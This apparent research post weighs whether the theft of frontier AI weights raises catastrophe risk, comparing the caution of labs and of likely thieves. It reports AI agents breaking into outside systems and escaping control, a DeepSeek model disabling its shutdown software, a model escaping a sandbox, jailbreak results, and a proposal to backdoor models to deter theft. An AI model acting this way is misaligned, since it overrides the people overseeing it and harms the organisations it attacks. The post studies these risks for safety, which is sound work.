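The case for weak security is strongest when rivals have similar amounts of computing power, expect to be able to steal from each other, and change their plans because of that expectation. It also depends on alignment being fairly easy. The commenter who devised the X and Y example accepts that more AGI projects may be better than fewer if misalignment is unlikely and the greater danger is that someone will use AI to seize power or invade another country. Theft also matters less if it takes an enormous amount of computing to get from a model that automates most AI research to one that could cause a catastrophe.

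If alignment is hard, a second actor holding the weights adds a second chance of a disastrous mistake that the other holder can't undo. Strong security then looks better, as long as it is in place before there is a model worth stealing and the developer uses the extra time to work on safety. If the developer instead used its lead to advance capabilities faster, it would give rivals a reason to race, as critics of better security fear.

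## How careful the present holders of frontier models are

The last step in the argument is that the thief is less careful than the holder. The likely holders are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the American companies that control most frontier models (the most capable models of their time). How a company acts when caution requires giving something up is better evidence of its care than its statements about safety, which are easy to make.

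### Five tests of caution

Caution is a willingness to hold a model back. Outsiders can't see this willingness directly, but they can look for five kinds of behaviour that should follow from it.

A careful developer tests a model before using it, including for work inside the company. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished product could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A careful developer also accepts delays that make it lose money or part of its lead. It keeps its commitments when they become inconvenient, and preferably lets somebody else enforce them. It lets outsiders check its work and publish what they find. After an accident, it quickly finds out what happened, tells the people affected and changes its practices.

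Any of these signs can mislead. A company might delay a model that isn't good enough to sell and say it did so for safety. It might also guard carefully against customers misusing its models but much less carefully against models misbehaving on their own, which is the danger that matters here.

### How outside experts grade the companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas, using company documents, research papers, press reports and a 35-question survey. Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

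| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
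| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades can mislead because the institute rounds down. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of a C+, and Anthropic's 2.66 is just short of a B-. The category most relevant to theft is existential safety, which covers a company's plans and research for controlling models at least as capable as people. Anthropic and OpenAI share the best grade, a D+, and the reviewers called the industry's efforts here "entirely inadequate". The grades are good evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do more than Meta, and that Meta does more than xAI, but they don't show that any of the five is careful enough.

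The reviewers praised OpenAI's external testing and Anthropic's tests of whether its models could do research on their own or scheme against their developers. But they told OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely, rather than afterwards. This matters for theft because an unreleased model is the one most worth stealing. They credited Google with extending its safety framework to cover misalignment and internal use. They said xAI's tests had "gaping holes", with no data on whether its models could automate AI research.

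The index has serious limits, most of which the institute acknowledges. The institute relies mainly on what companies choose to publish, cannot verify their claims, and often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Information sharing is one of the six areas, so a careful but secretive company would lose marks. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which a careful company could reasonably decline to do. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, said the framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

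The institute also couldn't assess how well companies protect their weights, because companies rarely disclose this. A company could therefore earn the top grade even if its best model was easy to steal. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed.

### Delays that cost something

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. It released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public in June. The delay probably cost Anthropic a good deal of revenue. The company was mainly worried about what customers might do with Mythos, so the episode is weaker evidence of how it would treat a model that might misbehave on its own.

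OpenAI's pauses had more to do with misalignment. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* says that smaller training runs continued and that the company had not paused all research or products. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a lead of four to seven months for closed models over Chinese open-weight ones. Two weeks is about 7 to 12 per cent of that lead, so the pause set OpenAI back, but not by much.

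A second pause was more open-ended. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot that it was not supposed to reach. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models and any work in which they used tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That condition comes close to the definition of caution, although OpenAI decides when it has met it.

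Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best single piece of evidence for OpenAI's caution, because the company acted on its own test results before any customers were harmed, though it was under heavy public pressure at the time.

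The decision also illustrates the argument about theft. OpenAI presumably still has the model's weights. Anyone who stole them would have a model that OpenAI thought unfit for release, and might know nothing about its faults beyond what newspapers have reported.

Anthropic also stopped some work after accidents. In August it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but he implied that the industry as a whole need not slow down. Comparable delays at Google and xAI are harder to find, which could mean that they are less cautious, had less to stop, or say less about it.

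### Commitments that bind

The companies weakened their written promises in 2026. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some companies now made pausing depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything lasting in its place.

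A theft that erased a company's lead would release it from a promise that depends on competitors. The leaders' calls for a general slowdown also depend on competitors. No company has offered to stop first, and the institute notes that the proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

The reviewers also looked at who inside each company could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. xAI has thresholds for dangerous abilities, but no procedure that links crossing them to deployment decisions. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the reviewers thought Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that bars people from criticising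 the company.

In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general that left its original nonprofit in control of the new for-profit company. Campaigners complain in *OpenAI Report Card* that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, and so answer to investors as well. One of the other two is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom the nonprofit appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding an independent director.

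The voluntary White House accord adds little to this. It has, however, given companies a reason to admit outsiders.

### Outside checks

Outsiders have usually examined models on the companies' terms. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could at least take the restrictions into account.

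METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were misaligned. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. xAI did not participate.

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators. Their job would include checking that the company kept its safety commitments and reporting incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

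Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is nothing like a bank regulator, because it is small and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. The objection is fair if METR is supposed to police Anthropic, but weaker if its job is to tell the public what it sees, because even a friendly observer can reveal things the company would not have volunteered.

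Both companies have since begun their programmes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes the team's terms. OpenAI named four groups on 16 November. The largest team OpenAI has described comes from Apollo Research, which set out its conditions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

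| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, under a pledge of ongoing access | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff can share almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of model architecture | Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publishing | Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but can ask for redactions in categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

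OpenAI's other assessors have narrower jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce, another research group, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

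thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which otherwise welcomes the programme, that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI fired three safety employees before the announcement. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

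OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. The programme improves on testing a finished model for a few days, but so far Anthropic's arrangement is much closer to what both companies promised.

METR used its access at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing the research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic's response will show whether the rewritten policy constrains it. However,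 thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow this acceleration, which readers need to judge how alarming the finding is.

### What the companies did after accidents

OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A company with good oversight would have learned of the attack from its own monitoring while it was happening.

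OpenAI did more once it knew what had happened, notifying the organisations affected, publishing a technical report and inviting outside investigators. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent only six days at the company in total. According to the magazine, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In September OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to lean towards openness when unsure how much an incident mattered.

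California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and that the agents also broke into databases holding sensitive health information and into OpenAI's own systems. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested these allegations. It also reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

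An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. That is at least partly right. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, in incidents going back to April. It disclosed a fourth case in September. Google and Meta have reported similar behaviour by their agents, though much less is public about how they responded. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies have often disclosed these incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them.

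xAI's absence from the list is not much comfort. Somebody has to look for an escaped agent, or notice the damage, before anyone can report it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

The companies' delays are also weaker evidence of care than they seem, because OpenAI and Anthropic announced their largest ones after their agents had broken into somebody else's systems. Stopping after an accident is more careful than carrying on, but it is not enough if the first serious accident could be irreversible. On present evidence, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly take more precautions than Google, and all three take more than Meta and xAI. But each of the leading companies has put agents to work before it could reliably contain them.

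### Who would decide after a theft

The developer might not be free to act on whatever caution it has. Governments have already overruled the companies in both directions.

In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic restrict its newest models over fears about their hacking ability. The Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, and the government lifted its restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It released the model to the public 13 days later, on 9 July. The government can therefore hold back a release quickly. But it was concerned about who could use the models, and it did not stop either company from training its next model or using its models internally.

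The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. The company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Giving up a government contract is good evidence of caution about misuse. Even so, the government used Anthropic's technology in military operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to media reports cited by NDTV. Journalists asked Amodei about the company's possible role in one strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, and he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. A developer's rules do limited good if it can't see how the state uses its model.

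In late September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. If China had just stolen the best American model, his administration would probably tighten security and limit who could use the model, as it did in June. It would also have a strong reason to press the developer to build a better one quickly. A company that wanted to spend six months making its next model safe would then have to persuade the White House as well as its investors.

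The government could instead order everyone to stop, and the events of June suggest it could do so within days. It would be more likely to do this if it saw the stolen model as an accident risk than if it saw the theft as a lost advantage it had to win back. The companies' safety work could influence that choice, because a developer that had already documented how its model misbehaves would have specific evidence to show the president.

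## How careful the likely thieves would be

People in the industry seem to worry most about theft by China. Its government could give the stolen weights to a Chinese company that already trains and runs large models. Those companies' safety record is therefore a useful guide to how China would treat a stolen model, though an imperfect one, because the government might prefer a military laboratory that publishes nothing.

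In July 2026 Transformer wrote that Chinese companies have "much worse safety practices" than American ones. It made the remark in passing, while arguing for tighter controls on chip sales, and gave no evidence. Other sources offer evidence for only part of the claim.

### What Chinese developers test and publish

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for published safety results on 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It found results for 31 models, only nine of which had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

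The percentage may make the developers look worse than they are. According to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, SemiAnalysis did not credit the other versions of a model with the main model's results, so a company that tested one model and released it in six sizes would score one out of six. SemiAnalysis also warned that companies may run tests without publishing them. DeepSeek, for example, says that it evaluates its models and attacks them to find weaknesses, but its description is too general for outsiders to check. SemiAnalysis made no comparable count for American developers.

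SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three dangers the firm examined (cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control). This finding doesn't depend on how versions are counted. The leading American companies publish safety reports for at least some of their major models.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in July that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, so they have made few promises that anyone could hold them to. The reviewers said that leaving the most serious dangers entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity". But they credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai with taking some precautions when using its models internally. Both companies scored higher than xAI.

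Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the Chinese developers Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models in the autumn of 2026. Alibaba also released its newest flagship Qwen model without its weights, although downloads had made the Qwen series popular around the world. The companies probably gave something up by taking these steps. But they acted after the government proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, so they may have been obeying the government more than being cautious. The steps may also not work very well. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous hacking material from a model's training data, but the model still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark.

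Moonshot seems to respond poorly to outside criticism. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week prompting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 model to ignore its safeguards, after which the model produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and not heard back.

American critics worry most about the habit of publishing weights, because a developer can't withdraw a model that others have downloaded. A company that releases weights after little published testing takes an irreversible step on thin evidence. But the habit is a poorer guide to what would happen after a theft, since a state that stole a model would probably keep it secret.

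### What outside tests of Chinese models found

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking method to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted to divert them from their task.

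CAISI is not a neutral judge, as its announcement opens with the American commerce secretary declaring that American AI dominates. Still, a gap between 94 and 8 per cent is hard to attribute to bias. The models are now old, but the problem seems to have continued. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's K3, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

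These tests measure protection against misuse, and a company that neglects it could still take misalignment seriously.

Tests by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, provide more evidence about misalignment. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model was safer than earlier versions in several ways. But when Fangcun warned the model that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it did so in 2 per cent. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

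K3 also broke out of a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute, though Ding and Anderson note that it did not try to attack other organisations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have gone further. The models' behaviour therefore gives little evidence that Chinese developers are doing much worse.

The bigger difference is who can check the companies. METR and Apollo Research now have teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside its companies, and relies on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. CAICT, a state-backed research institute that does some of this testing, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025 and put two in its high-risk category. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*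 (2026) notes that CAICT anonymised most of its reported results, so customers often can't tell which model did badly.

China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the Chinese institute's main job was to represent China abroad, and that it did not seem set up to test frontier models.

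### Whether Beijing would hold a model back

The Chinese government takes the possibility of losing control of AI seriously, at least in its official documents. CNA reports that an official safety framework from September 2024 did not rule out that a future AI could obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that an AI might suddenly become much more intelligent before doing these things. The cyberspace regulator's website later published an expert's explanation that the danger included threats to human survival. The 2026 version covers models that deceive their evaluators or hide what they can do.

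Chinese rules issued in May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents, and officials are drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. In November the state planning agency said it was speeding up work on safety standards covering a model's whole life, according to the Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* from Báo Mới. The American companies' latest joint commitments, by contrast, are voluntary. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that binding Chinese rules on incident reporting and on labelling AI-generated content gave Chinese firms stronger basic accountability than Western firms on some measures.

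The Indian Express reports SemiAnalysis' view that China's binding rules mainly govern products and their effects on users, and that the safety framework imposes no mandatory duties that depend on how capable a model is. A laboratory that used a stolen model to speed up its own research would have no public users, so those rules might hardly apply to it. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan says that regulation of the most advanced models mainly depends on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and prompt reports to the government.

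The Chinese government can delay a product. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government could also stop companies from publishing weights, and that it must therefore have judged the release of models such as K3 an acceptable risk. He thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not settled how to balance them.

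China moved towards controlling model weights in October 2026, when it proposed export licences for the weights of the largest and best Chinese models. The thresholds include two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had passed by then, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a spokesperson said the controls were partly meant to keep AI under human control. In ChinaTalk's view, the rules on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. The draft also promises easier licensing for open-source AI. It covers only transfers abroad, so it would not limit what a Chinese laboratory did with a model at home.

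Official advisers show little interest in slowing down. In December 2026 Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told the South China Morning Post that "development is the main thing" and that fear should not lead to restrictions on progress. According to the Russian news agency TASS, which relayed his remarks, he would restrict only systems that can change their own goals or go beyond their design. That exception describes misaligned models quite well, but it would help only if the people in charge could recognise such a model. Fangcun's experience with a model that seemed to know it was being watched suggests that this could be hard.

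Transformer's "much worse" is fair in that Chinese developers publish less, do less to prevent misuse and face fewer independent checks than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But some Chinese developers are no worse than some American ones, and Beijing does care about losing control of AI. President Trump says he won't put on the brakes, and Gao says much the same. Either government would be under great pressure to use a stolen model that let it catch up.

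### Smaller states, criminals and insiders

A smaller state that obtained the weights of a leading model would probably have little experience of making such a model safe. It would have fewer specialists and computers for testing the model than the model's developer. If it bought the weights from another thief, it might not know exactly which model it had. Its leaders would have some reason to be careful, since a government that wants AI for surveillance or defence needs a system that does what it is told. Its shortage of chips would limit how widely it could use the model. These are inferences from its circumstances, and a small state with a strong research community could do better.

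There is already evidence of how criminals use powerful models. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China (2026) cites public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Models without safeguards are easy to find. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which means that someone has removed a model's training to refuse requests.

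In these cases, people misused the models deliberately, and the models did what their users wanted. The cases are still relevant to accidents, because a gang that sends an AI agent into a bank's network has little reason to test it for hidden aims and good reason to avoid monitoring that could serve as evidence. The gang would be careful to avoid getting caught, which is different from being careful about what the agent might do on its own.

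An employee who published the weights out of conviction could be more careful than any of these thieves, and might know the model's faults better than the company's managers. But that care would not restrain the people who downloaded the model, and the least careful of them would matter most. If 100 groups could run it, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a disastrous mistake, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent. Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, which would limit the number of groups for a time.

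### The same intentions with less knowledge

A thief can be as cautious as the holder and still be more likely to use a misaligned model, because it knows less about the model. The holder's staff know about the model's faults, and the holder has a history of its training. If the model learned to cheat on one kind of exercise, for example, the holder knows where to look for similar behaviour. The holder can also compare the model with earlier versions to see when a fault first appeared. The thief has only the finished file, unless it stole the documents too.

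Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 30 per cent chance of being misaligned. If it is, the holder's tests would detect this 80 per cent of the time, and the thief's tests 40 per cent of the time. Neither would use a model that failed its own tests. The chance that the holder uses a misaligned model is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. For the thief it is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 per cent, although both follow the same rule.

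A thief that understood how weak its tests were could correct for this. After the model passed, the chance that it was misaligned would be about 8 per cent for the holder and 20 per cent for the thief. If neither would accept a risk above 10 per cent, the thief should not use the model. Ignorance is therefore most dangerous when the thief doesn't realise how much it doesn't know. That could easily happen, because passing a weak test looks the same as passing a strong one, and officials who had paid for the theft would want results.

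The holder's advantage is smallest just after training, when the model is most worth stealing, and it grows as the holder goes on testing.

Almost any thief would also have to keep the model secret, so it could hardly invite outside evaluators or ask other laboratories about strange behaviour. It would probably want to retrain the model too, if only to stop it from refusing certain work. Retraining might remove some of the caution the holder had built in, and the holder's test results would then no longer describe the thief's version. One extreme outcome that multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* ranks among the most important to prevent is that a state or company steals a model that can improve itself, gives it computing power without proper controls, and loses control of the resulting superintelligence.

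### Whether theft attracts risk-takers

People who steal a model may also be more willing than average to take risks. Suppose ten governments could steal a model, and five are careful and five are reckless. If each careful government has a 20 per cent chance of trying and each reckless one has a 60 per cent chance, then on average one careful government and three reckless ones would try. Three quarters of the governments attempting theft would be reckless, compared with half of those able to attempt it.

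Actors willing to steal model weights may also be less careful with a dangerous model if the two involve similar risks. The risks may be similar for a company or an employee, since theft could end in prison, and somebody who accepts that danger for a quick gain might well accept others. But espionage is routine for states, including careful ones, and the officials who order a theft are unlikely to be the engineers who decide how to run the model. A government might even steal a rival's model because it feared the model was dangerous and wanted to study it. The argument therefore applies better to rival companies than to China.

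### Fear of a trap

Some thieves might be more careful than the holder because they wouldn't trust the stolen model. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, has suggested that a developer could deter theft by planting a backdoor in its model, meaning a hidden behaviour that a secret signal sets off. For example, the model might work normally until a prompt contained a certain phrase, then start putting errors into the code it wrote. The thief could not find a backdoor by inspecting the model's billions of weights, and its tests would be unlikely to include the right signal, so it could never be sure that the model didn't have one.

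A developer could deter theft by falsely claiming to have planted a backdoor in its model, as long as thieves believed the claim. A thief that took the threat seriously might keep the model off the internet, check its work with other models and never give it access to weapons or power stations. These precautions would also restrain a misaligned model. Backdoored and deceptively aligned models both behave well in tests and badly later, so a search for one might find the other.

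A real backdoor would be risky for the holder too. Anyone who learned the signal could turn the model against the holder's customers, who would also object to the company hiding sabotage in its product. The backdoor would do less to deter a thief that wanted the model only for research, because the thief could repeat experiments and check the results, although subtle errors might still waste months.

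Even without a backdoor, a thief might be wary of a foreign model. The American committees warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that a company that adopts a model also takes on its developers' priorities. But the same report found that American companies already use Chinese models widely, because they are cheap and almost as good as the best, and that much of this use is hard to track. A Chinese laboratory might likewise use an American model far better than its own, despite suspicion in Beijing.

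People inspect models more closely when they are suspicious of them. According to Colville, researchers noticed some Qwen models contacting Alibaba's servers without permission, and follow-up work concluded that this was probably an accident. A similar quirk in a domestic model might have attracted less attention. But a thief could reason that a stolen model is safer than a free one, because its developer never meant the thief to have it. The threat of a backdoor would weaken that reasoning.

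### If the holder is Chinese

Chinese officials have begun to worry about losing their country's own models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that they discussed tougher penalties for AI theft with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Chinese developers have published the weights of most of their best models, so there has been little to steal so far. That is changing. Alibaba, for example, decided to keep its newest Qwen model closed.

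If American spies stole a closed Chinese model that was ahead of anything in the United States, the government could give it to Anthropic or OpenAI, which publish far more safety work than its developer. Judging by that published work, the Americans would then be more careful than the developer. But the government might choose xAI or a military contractor instead, and the outside evaluators now working at American companies might have no access to a secret project. The Americans would also know less about the model than its developer did.

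An American thief would have the same disadvantage as a Chinese one, because neither would have trained the model. But the claim that thieves have worse intentions or weaker institutions was about particular countries and companies, so it does not hold when the roles are reversed.

The same is true within one country. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic scores 2.01 points above xAI and 1.78 above Z.ai. By those scores alone, a theft from Anthropic by xAI would be slightly worse than one by Z.ai, and a theft from xAI by Anthropic would put the model in better hands. Both examples are hypothetical, and an Anthropic willing to steal from a competitor would deserve a lower score. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart, so their scores don't show which would be more careful with a model stolen from the other.

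### Holder and thief, pair by pair

| Holder | Thief | Who would probably be more careful | How firm the comparison is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | China, working with a Chinese developer | The holder, because of its published testing and its knowledge of the model | Moderate. The evidence on testing is good, but it says little about secret projects |
| xAI | China, working with a Chinese developer | The holder, but only because it knows the model better | Weak. Alibaba and Z.ai score higher than xAI |
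| Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | A smaller state | The holder | Moderate at best. It rests on reasoning about the state's resources |
| Any leading developer | Criminals | The holder | Firm |
| Any leading developer | An employee who publishes the weights | The holder, because it can still restrict the model | Firm, however careful the employee is |
| Anthropic or OpenAI | An American company with a weaker record | The holder | Moderate. The company's willingness to steal also counts against it |
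| A Chinese developer | The United States, working with Anthropic or OpenAI | Unclear. The thief has the better record and the holder knows the model | Weak |
| A Chinese developer | Another Chinese developer | The holder, slightly | Weak |

The comparison with China matters most, because a leading state is the thief most likely to succeed and to put the model to serious use. That comparison is also the most likely to change. If China's mandatory standard for agents covers models that laboratories use internally, and if Anthropic and OpenAI keep loosening their promises to pause, the holder's only remaining advantage could be that it knows the model better.

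## How the harm of theft depends on the difficulty of alignment

The danger a careless thief adds depends on how hard the stolen model is to align. If alignment is easy, even a fairly careless thief might run the model without an accident, so the theft adds little danger. If alignment is so hard that nobody could run the model safely, the theft adds a great deal of danger unless the holder was going to run the model anyway.

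### A rough formula

Let h be the chance that the holder causes a catastrophe if nobody steals its model, and h′ the chance that it does so after a theft has cut its lead. Let d be the chance that the thief deploys the stolen model, and t the chance of a catastrophe if it does. The thief then causes a catastrophe with probability d × t. The world escapes only if the holder and the thief both avoid one, so if their failures are independent, the risk after a theft is

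1 − (1 − h′)(1 − dt).

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula. The probability d that the thief deploys the model is 0.5 in every case.

| Case | h | h′ | t | Risk without a theft | Risk after a theft, independent failures | Risk after a theft, failures that coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful holder, reckless thief | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 10% | 44% | 40% |
| Holder and thief equally reckless | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
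| Easy alignment | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Very hard alignment, holder deploys anyway | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| Very hard alignment, holder would have stopped | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 5% | 74% | 72.5% |

For the careful holder and the reckless thief, the combined risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. The holder's own risk doubles because the holder hurries, but most of the increase in combined risk comes from the thief.

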